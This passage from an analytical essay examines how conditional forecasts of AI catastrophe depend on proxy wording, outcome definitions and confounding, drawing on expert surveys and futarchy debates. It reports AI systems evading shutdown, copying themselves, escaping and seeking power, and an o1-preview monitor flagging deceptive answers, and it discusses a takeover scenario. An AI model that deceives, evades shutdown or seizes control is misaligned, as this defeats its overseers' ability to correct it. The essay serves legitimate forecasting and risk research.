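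There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works. Citing their own research from 2021, they report that its scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy scores, at least in the short run. They still call it a "silver standard", to be trusted only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps predict things that people can check. They also suggest attaching a reciprocal question to every long-range question that will eventually resolve, so that forecasters get some feedback immediately.

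Success on short-range questions may not carry over to questions about extinction. Good short-range forecasters have learned from seeing many of their predictions come true or fail, which is a large part of why their opinions are worth predicting. Nobody has had that practice with extinction. If both teams make the same mistake, each will correctly predict the other's mistaken answer and score well.

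The method can penalize a forecaster who notices the mistake. Suppose a forecaster finds a strong argument that the risk is 20%, but expects the other team to say 2%. If the penalty is the squared difference from the other team's answer, the forecaster can expect a penalty of 0.0324 for answering 20% and none for answering 2%. Answering honestly is the better strategy only if the other team is likely to find the argument too.

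Choosing the teams is especially awkward when opinion is split. In the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.1% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. If a team had six people at 0.1% and five at 25%, its median would be 0.1%. Replacing one skeptic with a concerned participant would raise the median to 25%, so forecasters predicting it would mostly be guessing who was on the team.

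When a condition is vague, each team also has to guess how the other will read it. This might help if it leads everyone to the most natural reading, but it would also penalise a forecaster who had a different and perhaps better reading.

### Who fills in the details

Critics of unresolvable conditions object that each respondent fills in the missing details differently. Defenders can reply that respondents also do this with checkable conditions, where it is harder to notice. For example, a forecaster told that AI has killed 1,000 people still has to imagine how it happened, what governments did next and whether anyone understood the cause.

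A pilot survey supports the reply. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI progress had tripled in speed. Its detailed definition required "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, to grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. The experts generally took this to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

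But the reply leaves out the difference between beliefs and meanings. P(U|c) is supposed to average over all the ways c could come true, weighted by how likely each is. If two people disagree about whether a tripling of speed would bring AGI, their forecasts should differ because they disagree about the world. But their forecasts may also differ when they agree about everything except what "hard" means.

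Suppose two forecasters agree that catastrophe is 50% likely if alignment is impossible and 5% likely if it is possible but expensive, and that the expensive case is four times as likely as the impossible one. Asked how likely catastrophe is if alignment is hard, one takes "hard" to mean impossible and answers 50%, while the other includes both cases and answers 14% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%). Precise criteria would remove this gap, but so would a sentence specifying which cases "hard" includes, even if nobody could ever check which case had come about.

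## Does the choice of proxy change the catastrophe probability?

A forecaster who uses one fixed meaning of "hard" should still give different catastrophe probabilities for different proxies, because proxies are wrong in different cases. Suppose the forecaster thinks alignment has a 40% chance of being hard, and that catastrophe is 40% likely if it is and 5% likely if it isn't. The overall probability of catastrophe, P(U), is then 19%.

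In an example with 100 possible futures, alignment is hard in 40 and not in the other 60. A fairly accurate proxy resolves yes in 90% of the hard futures and 10% of the others, or 42 in all. Alignment is hard in 36 of those 42, so P(U|c) is 35%. A looser proxy resolves yes in 90% of the hard futures but also in 60% of the others. Alignment is then hard in only half of the futures where the proxy resolves yes, and P(U|c) falls to 22.5%, just as it falls when a panel is unreliable.

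| Proxy | Yes if alignment is hard | Yes if it isn't | Overall chance of a yes | Catastrophe given a yes | Catastrophe given a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 10% | 42% | 35% | 7% |
| Loose | 90% | 60% | 72% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Strict | 45% | 5% | 21% | 35% | 15% |

The strict proxy misses more than half of the hard futures but gives the same P(U|c) as the accurate one. P(U|c) depends only on how many times more likely a yes is when alignment is hard than when it isn't, and that is nine times for both proxies. The risk falls a good deal after a no on the accurate proxy, but is still 15% after a no on the strict one.

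All these figures assume that the proxy carries no information about catastrophe beyond whether alignment is hard. That is, P(U|hard and c) = P(U|hard), and likewise when alignment isn't hard. P(U|c) must then lie between 5% and 40% for any proxy. Real proxies often break this assumption. A disaster that kills a million people is evidence that AI systems already control dangerous things, which could push the estimate above 40%. A badly failed safety test might frighten governments into acting, which could lower it. Two proxies can therefore give different estimates because one is a less accurate sign of whether alignment is hard, or because one carries other information about catastrophe, and P(U|c) alone isn't enough to tell which.

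### Four stand-ins for hard alignment

The trees project allows a rough comparison. McCaslin and colleagues asked concerned experts and skeptical superforecasters about several conditions that could serve as proxies for alignment being hard. The outcome was always extinction by 2100. On average, the experts put the probability of that outcome, P(U), at 16.8%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%.

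| Condition | Experts' relative risk | Experts' chance of a yes | Superforecasters' relative risk | Superforecasters' chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI by 2070 (CX70) | 1.5 | 46% | 0.8 | 34% |
| High AI spending, hard alignment and political neglect by 2070 (VL70) | 4.2 | 19% | 1.3 | 38% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050 (ZA50) | 1.4 | 54% | 2.4 | 38% |
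| Deception incident by 2030 (ZD30) | 1.1 | 66% | 3.2 | 32% |

Multiplying the experts' average P(U) by these relative risks gives about 25% for "no aligned AGI" and 71% for VL70. The superforecasters' figures run from 0.2% to 0.8%. If those numbers were sound, the experts' probability of extinction if alignment is hard would be almost three times as high using VL70 as using "no aligned AGI".

These results are only indicative, though. Six experts answered CX70 and five answered each of the other three, and because questions were assigned at random, the 25% and the 71% come from somewhat different groups of experts. VL70 also adds high spending and political neglect to hard alignment, and someone might find that combination alarming without thinking that hard alignment alone is so bad.

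Multiplying a published relative risk by the group's average P(U) is also risky, though McCaslin and colleagues do it for a diagram. Each published relative risk is an average of individual ratios, and a ratio can be enormous for someone whose initial forecast is low. Suppose four experts put extinction at 20% and would keep that forecast if the condition were met, while a fifth would go from 5% to 80%. Their ratios are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, which average 4. Multiplying 4 by the average P(U) of 17% gives 68%, but the average of the five conditional forecasts is 32%.

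Something like this probably happened with VL70. If the condition has a 19% chance and extinction has a 71% chance given the condition, then futures where VL70 resolves yes account for 13.4 of the experts' 16.8 percentage points of risk, and the risk in all other futures is about 4%. Concerned experts are unlikely to believe the risk would be that low, since VL70 resolves no if Congress merely talks about AI safety as much as it once talked about Covid. Across all the experts' answers on questions for 2040 to 2070, the middle half of the relative risks lay between 1.0 and 2.0, which also suggests that a few large ratios produced the 4.2. McCaslin and colleagues have released the survey data, so anyone could replace the rough 71% with the real average.

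One of the clearer cases among the superforecasters is CX30, in which AI locks many people out of things such as bank accounts or voting. If that happened, one superforecaster would raise the chance of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven averaged no change. The published relative risk of 13.4 doesn't match any of the eight forecasters' answers.

CX50, in which AI kills more than a million people and the world responds badly, had an average relative risk of 23.2, again largely because of one person. The researchers later asked seven of the superforecasters to suppose that CX50, CX30 and two other alarming events had all happened. This time the researchers averaged the probabilities before dividing, and the relative risk was 10.7. Three more alarming events shouldn't make extinction less likely, so much of the fall is probably due to the change in averaging, though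 two of the superforecasters had also raised their baseline estimates by then.

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether questions differed in how informative they were, measured as a percentage of the maximum. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two questions in either group. Among the experts, the difference closest to significance was between "no aligned AGI" and a question about declining social institutions, with a p-value of 0.638, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They report no such test for relative risk.

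One broader difference among the experts was statistically significant. Questions from the trees project that resolve in 2050 or 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, while those that resolve in 2030 averaged 0.63% (p = 0.043). The result held up when the researchers removed any single question or respondent. This makes the table above harder to interpret, because the deception incident has a 2030 deadline and "no aligned AGI" has a 2070 deadline. The experts may have reacted to the dates as much as to the kind of evidence.

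Comparing an expert's vague prompt with the criteria that replaced it would be more useful still. The interviewees' answers about their own prompts moved their estimates by an average factor of 1.89. The experts who rated finished questions gave an average relative risk of 1.2 for the 2030 questions and 1.8 for the later ones. The interviewees had picked events that would change their own minds, while the experts in the survey were rating events that worried other people, so the lower figures don't show that writing criteria weakened the conditions.

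### More conditions, steadier groups

The adversarial collaboration is better for this purpose because each group had eleven people, who each considered more than 30 conditions. Rosenberg and colleagues report the median estimate of existential catastrophe under each condition, though not everyone answered every question. The concerned group's median P(U) was 25% at the start of the project and 20% at the end.

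Three of the conditions are possible stand-ins for strong governance:

| Condition, by 2030 | Concerned group's chance of a yes | Catastrophe given a yes | Catastrophe given a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international agreements pause AI development for at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.75% |
| The US and China belong to an intergovernmental body that promotes AI safety standards | 25% | 17% | 22.2% |
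| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% | 21% |

Depending on the proxy it used for strong governance, a report could correctly cite this study for the claim that concerned experts put the risk at 9% or at 21%. The choice hardly changed the skeptics' medians, which were 0.09%, 0.10% and 0.10% for the same three conditions.

Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. Several conditions made no difference to the median concerned participant, yet the group's median estimate still varied from one of these conditions to another. It was 21% whether or not AI wrote academic articles and popular apps by itself, but 25% whether or not the American economy grew by 4% a year. People may have changed their baseline between rounds, or slightly different people may have answered. A four-point gap between two conditions therefore means little. That includes the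 gap between 17% for the intergovernmental body and 21% for required testing, but the 9% for a pause is clearly lower than both.

The estimates also differ for conditions in which alignment goes well. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 2% given a theoretical solution to alignment, 6% if prominent alignment researchers halved their own estimates, and 8% given a language model that never describes violence. If a forecaster used the absence of one of these as a proxy for hard alignment, the estimate would be 23.8%, 32.4% or 23.75%, respectively. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated these last three figures from participants' other answers.

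The absence of a solution by 2030 couldn't have raised the estimate much, because the median participant already thought it 95% likely. Relative risk can be at most 1 / P(c), so a forecaster who starts at 25% can't go above 26.3%, even if they think hard alignment means near-certain catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked their question about METR's evaluations twice, in almost the same words. Participants spent about ten minutes on the quick version and about an hour on the in-depth one.

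| Question | Concerned median, quick version | Concerned median, in-depth version | Skeptical median, quick version | Skeptical median, in-depth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can copy themselves and evade shutdown | 20% | 25% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Escalating AI disasters | 37% | 17% | 0.32% | 1.3% |

For the question about copying, the skeptics' conditional estimate quadrupled even though the condition had barely changed. That increase is as large as the spread among the superforecasters' four figures for hard alignment in the trees project. More time to think, or an argument read in the meantime, can evidently change an estimate as much as a new proxy can.

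The question about escalating disasters moved the two groups in opposite directions. In the concerned group, the quick version raised the probability of catastrophe to 37%, well above the baseline, while the in-depth version lowered it slightly, to 17%. The researchers had made the in-depth version more rigorous, which may have changed what participants imagined. But participants also had more time, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point difference the wording caused.

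### One question rewritten between surveys

The trees project includes an accidental experiment on wording. The prompt for CQ30 was that creating an extinction-level virus is physically possible and that the technology is available to small actors. When the superforecasters first judged it, the writers had finished only part of the criteria. The draft required a panel to agree that people could create a virus above certain levels of contagiousness and deadliness, but it gave those levels only as X and Y. The panel also had to see a greater than 1% chance that such a virus would infect at least 95% of humanity. The rest was a bracketed note suggesting that the technology should be within reach of groups with modest funding, perhaps like al-Qaeda before 2001.

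The finished version depends on two judgements by a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists. At least 60% must agree that within 70 years people will probably be able to create a pathogen that could threaten extinction. At least 30% must agree that such a pathogen could probably be made for less than $5 million in that time. This condition is weaker than the prompt in one important respect, because the technology may be 70 years away, while the prompt described it as already available.

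Based on one superforecaster's answers, the draft had 43% of the maximum value of information and the finished version had 1.2%. This change accounts for most of the drop in the group's average, from 7.84% to 1.37%.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may be responsible. This is plausible, because a small group that can build an extinction-level virus today is far more frightening than a panel's opinion about what will be feasible by the end of the century. But the superforecasters also spent about one minute on the draft question and about 20 minutes on the finished one, and they answered in a different format. The surveys were also two months apart, during a busy period for AI.

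The same superforecaster's rating for CX30 rose from 1.8% of the maximum to 25%, although the question's wording did not change. A fall of similar size after a rewording is therefore not strong evidence that the new wording caused it.

The other 2030 questions were about as unstable. Across all of them, the correlation between superforecasters' ratings in the two surveys was 0.03, which is almost no relationship. A question about deep learning revenue was worthless by everyone's ratings in the quick survey but came second among the 2030 questions in the slower one. Ratings of the later questions were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.99, but this largely reflects the few questions with high scores. For questions that scored below 1% of the maximum, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4.

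The superforecasters' average baseline, P(U), also rose from 0.25% to 0.94% between July 2023 and early 2024, although the definition of extinction stayed the same. Two people accounted for the change, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. A researcher who asked about one proxy in the summer and another in the spring might have wrongly attributed the nearly fourfold rise to the change of proxy.

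### Changing the catastrophe instead

The wording of the outcome can matter more than the wording of the condition. The trees project counted only a fall in the human population below 5,000, while Rosenberg and colleagues used existential catastrophe and tried broader outcomes too:

| Outcome | Median, concerned group | Median, skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 25% | 0.1% |
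| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The severe harms in the last row include extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The skeptics' estimate is ten times as high for the death of 60% of humanity as for existential catastrophe. Few of the conditions they considered changed their estimate that much. The concerned group's estimate rises by only about a quarter, presumably because its members think an AI that killed most people would probably go on to kill the rest.

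The institute's 2022 tournament found a similar effect. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median AI expert there gave a 12% chance of an AI "catastrophe" by 2100 but a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the definition of existential catastrophe leaves out most of the danger. Greenblatt expects an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future, to come with a booming economy, and expects whoever is in power to keep some people alive. The systems might kill billions and spare the rest, or they might kill nobody, gaining legal rights and slowly acquiring most of the world's wealth through their work. Neither outcome would necessarily bring the economy below $1 trillion or the population below a million. Greenblatt estimates that the definition covers only about a quarter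 of the existential catastrophe expected from AI takeover. Someone who shared this view and gave such a takeover a 40% chance would have added only 10 percentage points to their survey answer for it.

The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After several interviews, they still had no satisfactory criteria for that or for a permanent dystopia. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough, and the concerned participants' high estimates suggest that these outcomes captured much of what those participants feared. The researchers agreed that control of resources and power needed a better definition. They liked Greenblatt's suggested test of whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people.

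The concerned group and the skeptics had already forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. But people might hand over power willingly and be glad they did, so displacement would not necessarily be a catastrophe.

The 60% question doesn't fully address Greenblatt's point, because a takeover that killed a tenth of humanity, or nobody, wouldn't count under it either. It does suggest that the concerned group pictured something deadlier than Greenblatt did.

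Changing the outcome can also change how much a condition appears to matter. Suppose takeover is 40% likely if alignment is hard and 4% likely if it isn't, so hard alignment makes it ten times likelier. If half of takeovers kill nearly everyone when alignment is hard, but only a tenth do when it isn't, the probabilities of a takeover that kills nearly everyone are 20% and 0.4%, and hard alignment makes that outcome 50 times likelier. If the same share of takeovers were this deadly in both cases, the ratio would stay at ten. The researchers said that using the less extreme outcome didn't seem to greatly change which questions ranked highest, but they had collected only a little data on it.

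### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of the proxy, researchers would have to change the condition and keep everything else the same. One version might work like this:

1. Recruit forecasters with a wide range of views and record each person's P(U), using one definition of catastrophe throughout.
2. Randomly assign each person one version of "alignment is hard": the bare phrase, the phrase with a sentence explaining it, a failed benchmark, an incident count or a panel's verdict. The versions should have the same deadline, and none should add unrelated requirements such as political neglect.
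3. Ask for P(c), P(U|c) and P(U|not c), with the same time limit for every version.
4. Ask people given a checkable proxy how likely it would be to resolve yes if alignment were hard, and if it weren't. Also ask for P(U) in each case.
5. Put the same questions to everyone again a few weeks later, unchanged.

The fourth step would show why the probabilities changed. A researcher could use each person's answers in the calculation at the start of this section to predict P(U|c) from the proxy's expected mistakes. If the person's actual P(U|c) was much higher, they must have taken the proxy as a sign of other problems too. The repeated questions would measure how much answers change when nothing is rewritten, a comparison that CQ30 lacks.

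The experiment would need far more people than the existing studies had. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, it would need about 63 people for each version, or 315 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 35% and 22.5% at the usual significance level. Measuring each person's change from their own P(U) could reduce that number, since much of the variation comes from how worried people are to begin with.

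Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest current work is a public Metaculus series in which McCaslin and colleagues invite people to forecast the same extinction question alongside four different indicator questions. The series keeps the outcome fixed and could attract many more forecasters than the original survey. But people choose which questions to answer, so different proxies may attract different forecasters. The four indicators also describe different events rather than alternative ways of checking one vague condition.

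## Does a forecast given strong governance show what governance would do?

A government deciding whether to negotiate an AI treaty wants to know how much the treaty would lower the risk. The conditional forecast P(U|treaty) is instead the risk as judged by someone who has just learned that a treaty exists. One likely reason countries sign treaties is fear. If they tend to sign after a frightening incident, the existence of a treaty is a sign of danger even if the treaty makes everyone safer.

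The government wants the interventional probability, which statisticians write as P(U|do(treaty)). This is the chance of catastrophe if somebody brought the treaty about from outside, whatever else was happening. P(U|treaty) is the observed probability, the chance of catastrophe given that the treaty exists.

### A treaty that follows a warning

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a severe warning, such as a deadly accident caused by AI. Countries sign a treaty 60% of the time after a warning and 10% of the time otherwise. After a warning, catastrophe is 40% likely without a treaty and 25% likely with one. If there is no warning, the figures are 5% and 3%. The treaty therefore reduces the risk in both cases. In 1,000 possible futures, the numbers work out like this:

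| | Futures | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a treaty | 180 | 25% | 45 |
| Warning, no treaty | 120 | 40% | 48 |
| No warning, treaty | 70 | 3% | 2.1 |
| No warning, no treaty | 630 | 5% | 31.5 |

A treaty exists in 250 futures, and 47.1 of them end in catastrophe, so P(U|treaty) is 18.8%. Of the 750 futures without a treaty, 79.5 end in catastrophe, so P(U|no treaty) is 10.6%. Catastrophe is almost twice as likely in the futures with a treaty because 72% of them had a warning, compared with 16% of the futures without a treaty. A minister who compared only the two probabilities might wrongly conclude that treaties cause the increase.

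To find the effect of imposing the treaty, we have to keep the chance of a warning at 30% either way:

- With the treaty in every future, the risk is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 3% = 9.6%.
- With the treaty in no future, the risk is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%.

Imposing the treaty would therefore cut the risk by more than a third. This assumes an imposed treaty would work as well as one that countries chose to sign, but governments that had never been frightened might cheat. If the treaty did nothing in futures without a warning, imposing it would reduce the risk only to 11%.

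The bias can also make a treaty look more effective than it is. Suppose the treaty is useless, but countries that already cooperate are more likely to sign it. There is a 30% chance that they cooperate, and they sign 60% of the time if they do and 10% if they don't. The risk is 5% with cooperation and 20% without. P(U|treaty) is then 9.2% and P(U|no treaty) is 17.6%, so the treaty appears to nearly halve the risk even though it has no effect.

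Forecasters expect AI incidents to prompt regulation. At a two-day workshop, Metaculus forecasters and outside experts thought meaningful US policy action on AI before 2027 was unlikely, but more likely if an AI incident happened first. Metaculus reports that only five or six people answered each question, so this is thin evidence. The European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their models escaped in the summer of 2026, which fits the same pattern.

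### What forecasters suppose about the cause

McCaslin and colleagues didn't need causal links because they were looking for warning signs, which need not cause anything. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. They thought a finding of fivefold help would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Readers wouldn't take this to mean that publishing the trial would cause the outbreak. A question about a treaty has the same form, but treaties can change the risk, so it is tempting to read the forecast as an estimate of the treaty's effect.

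Ranking questions by value of information can also give a low rank to a question about a good policy. In the warning example, suppose countries signed a treaty after only 25% of warnings instead of 60%. P(U|treaty) would be 14.4% and P(U|no treaty) 14.2%. A forecaster who learned whether a treaty existed would barely change their estimate of the risk, so the question would score close to zero. But imposing the treaty would cut the risk from 15.5% to 9.6%.

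The wording of a condition can leave forecasters unsure what to assume about its cause. MD40, the trees project's question about an international AI body, leaves out the disaster that led countries to cooperate in the original prompt. Forecasters should average over every way the body might come about, but some may not. In the warning example, three forecasters with identical beliefs about AI and treaties could give different answers. One who pictured a warning would answer 25%, one who pictured a calm negotiation would answer 3%, and one who weighed both would answer 18.8%.

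The same doubt applies to the adversarial collaboration's most striking governance result, the concerned group's much lower estimate of catastrophe given an enforced pause in AI development. Participants may have thought that a pause would make AI much safer, that a world able to agree on a pause would handle other dangers well, or both. We can't tell from the estimates how much each belief contributed.

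Some participants also reacted to real news about governance. Rosenberg and colleagues report that six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and that three of the six attributed the change to greater attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. These three knew what had prompted the attention, so they didn't have to average over possible causes as someone answering MD40 would. They evidently took the attention as good news on balance, even though it followed the release of a more powerful model. But they were only three people, and attention is much weaker than a treaty. Their reaction shows that news about governance can lower an estimate of the risk, but not that governance lowers the risk itself.

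### The dispute over conditional markets

People who want to use prediction markets to choose policies have argued about this problem for years. In a conditional prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some outcome happens, and they get their money back if the condition is never met. If contracts on catastrophe given a treaty sold for 19 cents, the price would imply a P(U|treaty) of about 19%. In *My Best Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) recalls that in April 1996 he first proposed using such markets to advise on decisions. He later called their use in government "futarchy".

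In 2022, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compared conditional prediction markets to observational studies in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made a similar argument using an imagined US presidential election, and Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* restated the case in 2025. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. Much of this difference is because they also tend to be richer, thinner and healthier, and randomized trials suggest that vitamin D itself helps only a little, if at all. A market on nuclear war, conditional on Donald Trump sending the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, would have a similar flaw. The order could lead to war directly, but it would also suggest that Trump was in a mood to take other risks.

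Letting the market make the decision does not always solve this. In Dynomight's counterexample, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pays $1 for heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win. Bolton Bailey ran a real market on these coins and announced the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market ended. Before the announcement, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted.

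Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this if traders get refunds whenever the price ends below some threshold. Two traders might agree about what will happen if the market goes ahead, but disagree about what would have happened if it hadn't. They expect the same winnings and will pay the same price, so the price can't reflect their disagreement. Similarly, traders betting on a treaty would earn nothing for knowing what it would have done in a world that never signed one. Dynomight still favours more conditional markets, as long as people treat the prices like observational statistics.

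In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the coin prices are badly biased but blames an avoidable sequence in which traders set the prices, new information comes out, and the decision-makers then use it. If the decision-makers know nothing that the traders don't, the decision reveals nothing new. Hanson would therefore announce in advance when the decision will be made and let insiders trade. If the timing were uncertain, organisers could run a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives an example in which the bias would lead a company to keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but argues from a range of similar cases that such mistakes are rare.

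*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that a market can create the bias without any outside information. Suppose a government uses a market to decide whether to pass a stimulus package when a recession may be coming. If traders believe the package would pass only when most of them expected a recession, each will predict a weak economy if it passes. The market could then lead the government to reject a package that would have helped. The effect is largest when traders know little about the economy, which is when governments would most want a market's forecast.

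The essay's main real-world evidence comes from Ford, which ran markets on whether new car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Traders overpriced the unpopular features, perhaps because they assumed Ford would test only features with hidden merit. But Ford later told researchers that it may have refunded some bets listed as worthless in the data, which could also explain the overpricing.

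For long-range questions about AI governance, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Suppose someone forecasts in 2026 what will happen if countries sign a treaty by 2050. Governments will have more than two decades of incidents, elections and research to consider before they decide. Hanson identifies this sequence as a problem, so even a defender of decision markets should expect the forecast to be biased as a guide to the treaty's effect. Hanson's remedies would be much better suited to a market held in the last few days before a parliament votes on ratification.

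### Deciding at random

Choosing a policy at random would remove the link between treaties and warnings. In one of Hanson's versions, a government promises to roll two dice and, if both show a one, to flip a coin to decide on the policy. Forecasters compare what they expect to happen under each result of the coin flip. Accidents and rumours can't influence the coin, so any difference they expect must come from the policy.

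Because random decisions can be bad ones, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a government would otherwise make. In the warning example, this would cancel the treaty in an average of 12.5 of the 250 futures that would otherwise have it. A warning occurred in 72% of those 250 futures, so the risk without the treaty is 0.72 × 40% + 0.28 × 5% = 30.2%, compared with 18.8% with it. This comparison correctly shows that the treaty reduces the risk in the futures where countries want it.

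But a reader commenting on Hanson's proposal pointed out that the forecast has to specify that a treaty was randomly rejected. If the condition were only "no treaty", it would combine the 12.5 random rejections with 750 ordinary futures. P(U|no treaty) would then rise from 10.6% to 10.9%, and the treaty would still look harmful.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects to randomization on similar grounds, since randomizing a small share of decisions leaves most of the bias in place. Paying out bets only when the decision was random would remove the bias but invite manipulation. In the essay's example, 1% of decisions are random and officials follow the market in 80% of the rest. A contractor could then bet about 160 times the value of a government contract to push up its own price and still expect to break even, because the bets would almost always be refunded. An AI company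 that stood to lose from a treaty would have a similar incentive to manipulate the market.

A parliament is unlikely to decide at random whether to ratify an arms-control treaty, but forecasters in a survey can imagine that it did.

### Fixing the background

A simpler fix is to include the treaty's likely cause in the condition. A survey could ask for the risk with and without a treaty, first assuming a severe warning and then assuming none. In the example, the answers would be 25% with a treaty and 40% without one after a warning, and 3% and 5% if there was no warning. Anyone could then weight these by the 30% chance of a warning to get 9.6% with a treaty and 15.5% without one.

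The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a study in which 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, and at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The researchers then kept that condition and added two kinds of safeguard: AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and the law would require makers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. With these safeguards, the median expert's forecast fell to 0.4%.

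Comparing 1.25% with 0.4% is much fairer than comparing worlds with and without safeguards, because both figures assume that the dangerous ability exists. The difference between them could still reflect something other than the effect of the safeguards. For example, governments might require screening because somebody had just attempted an attack, and a forecaster who assumed this would give a higher estimate with the safeguards.

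A question can also hold too much fixed. A treaty might make the severe warning itself less likely, perhaps by stopping the project that would have caused the accident. Holding the chance of a warning at 30% would then leave out part of the treaty's benefit. A question should fix what happened before the policy and leave open whatever the policy might change.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues included six policies in their 2026 survey on the economics of AI. One was a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the US government would spend about 0.4% of GDP a year on improving AI. They asked for its economic effects both unconditionally and assuming rapid AI progress. Because the policy is meant to speed up progress, they also asked how it would change the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress.

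### Asking about the intervention

In the same survey, the researchers came close to asking directly for interventional forecasts. They asked what growth and labour force participation would be if the United States implemented exactly one of the policies by the end of 2026, and if it implemented none. Respondents could have read this as a request for either kind of forecast, so the researchers told them to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and to set aside the conditions, political or otherwise, under which the country might adopt it.

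That instruction matters for universal basic income, which the survey defined as paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month. Some respondents wrote that rapid AI progress would make it inevitable. Someone who learned that the United States had adopted the policy might therefore infer that AI had advanced quickly, and expect faster growth. With the instruction, the economists' median forecast was that the policy would not affect growth up to 2030 and would reduce labour force participation by two percentage points. They expected the Manhattan Project to add 0.2 points to annual growth and a retraining programme to add 0.1.

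These forecasts are about the economy rather than catastrophe, but the same wording would work for a treaty. Its drawback is that it can make the condition hard to picture. The economists' median chance that the United States would adopt universal basic income by the end of 2026 was below 1%. Respondents who set aside every reason for adopting it had to imagine Congress passing a huge programme for no reason, and they may have imagined this in different ways.

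The answers are also hard to score, because if the policy passes, nobody will see what would have happened without it. An ordinary conditional forecast can be compared with what happens once the condition is met, at least for outcomes such as growth. This is a reason to ask for both kinds of forecast. In the treaty example, a forecaster who answered 18.8% for a treaty that happened and 9.6% for an imposed one would show that they see treaties mainly as a response to danger.

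The need is greatest where researchers want forecasts to guide policy. According to its *About FRI* page, the Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional policy forecasts to find the most promising policies. Its *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace?* reports that six policies could halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe if countries fully implemented all of them. This causal claim holds only if the experts ignored what full implementation would reveal about relations between rival powers, since powers that had adopted all six policies would probably be getting on better already.

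In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, an expert panel recently estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, and predicted when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. A survey could combine these by asking for the risk of those deaths given that a government had restricted a release by 2030. It could then ask for the risk if a lottery, held on a date fixed today, had forced the same government to impose the same restriction.

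## Do criteria written years ahead keep their meaning?

McCaslin and colleagues wrote their criteria in 2022 and 2023, before and soon after GPT-4's release. Enough has happened since to check five questions about hard alignment against the state of the world in December 2026.

| Question | Deadline | Met so far? | Is that what its author meant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception incident (ZD30) | 2030 | Yes, by September 2024 at the latest | Not then, but an incident in 2026 came much closer |
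| Shutdown after power-seeking (ZA50) | 2050 | Yes, in July 2026 | Largely |
| No aligned AGI (CX70) | 2070 | Still open | Its capability tests no longer pick out AGI |
| High spending, hard alignment, political neglect (VL70) | 2070 | Still open, though its three-year window may have begun | Spending has probably run ahead of the revenue its author had in mind |
| OpenAI declares alignment solved (STQ205) | June 2027 | No | OpenAI has disbanded the team that was working on it |

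### Deception, as reported by the lab

The easiest way to meet ZD30 is for a top lab to report that one of its own advanced systems behaved deceptively. OpenAI did this in September 2024, only a month after McCaslin and colleagues released their report. In the system card for o1-preview, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI wrote that an automated monitor had flagged about 0.8% of a large sample of the model's answers as deceptive. In many of the flagged answers, the model had made up references that it couldn't look up.

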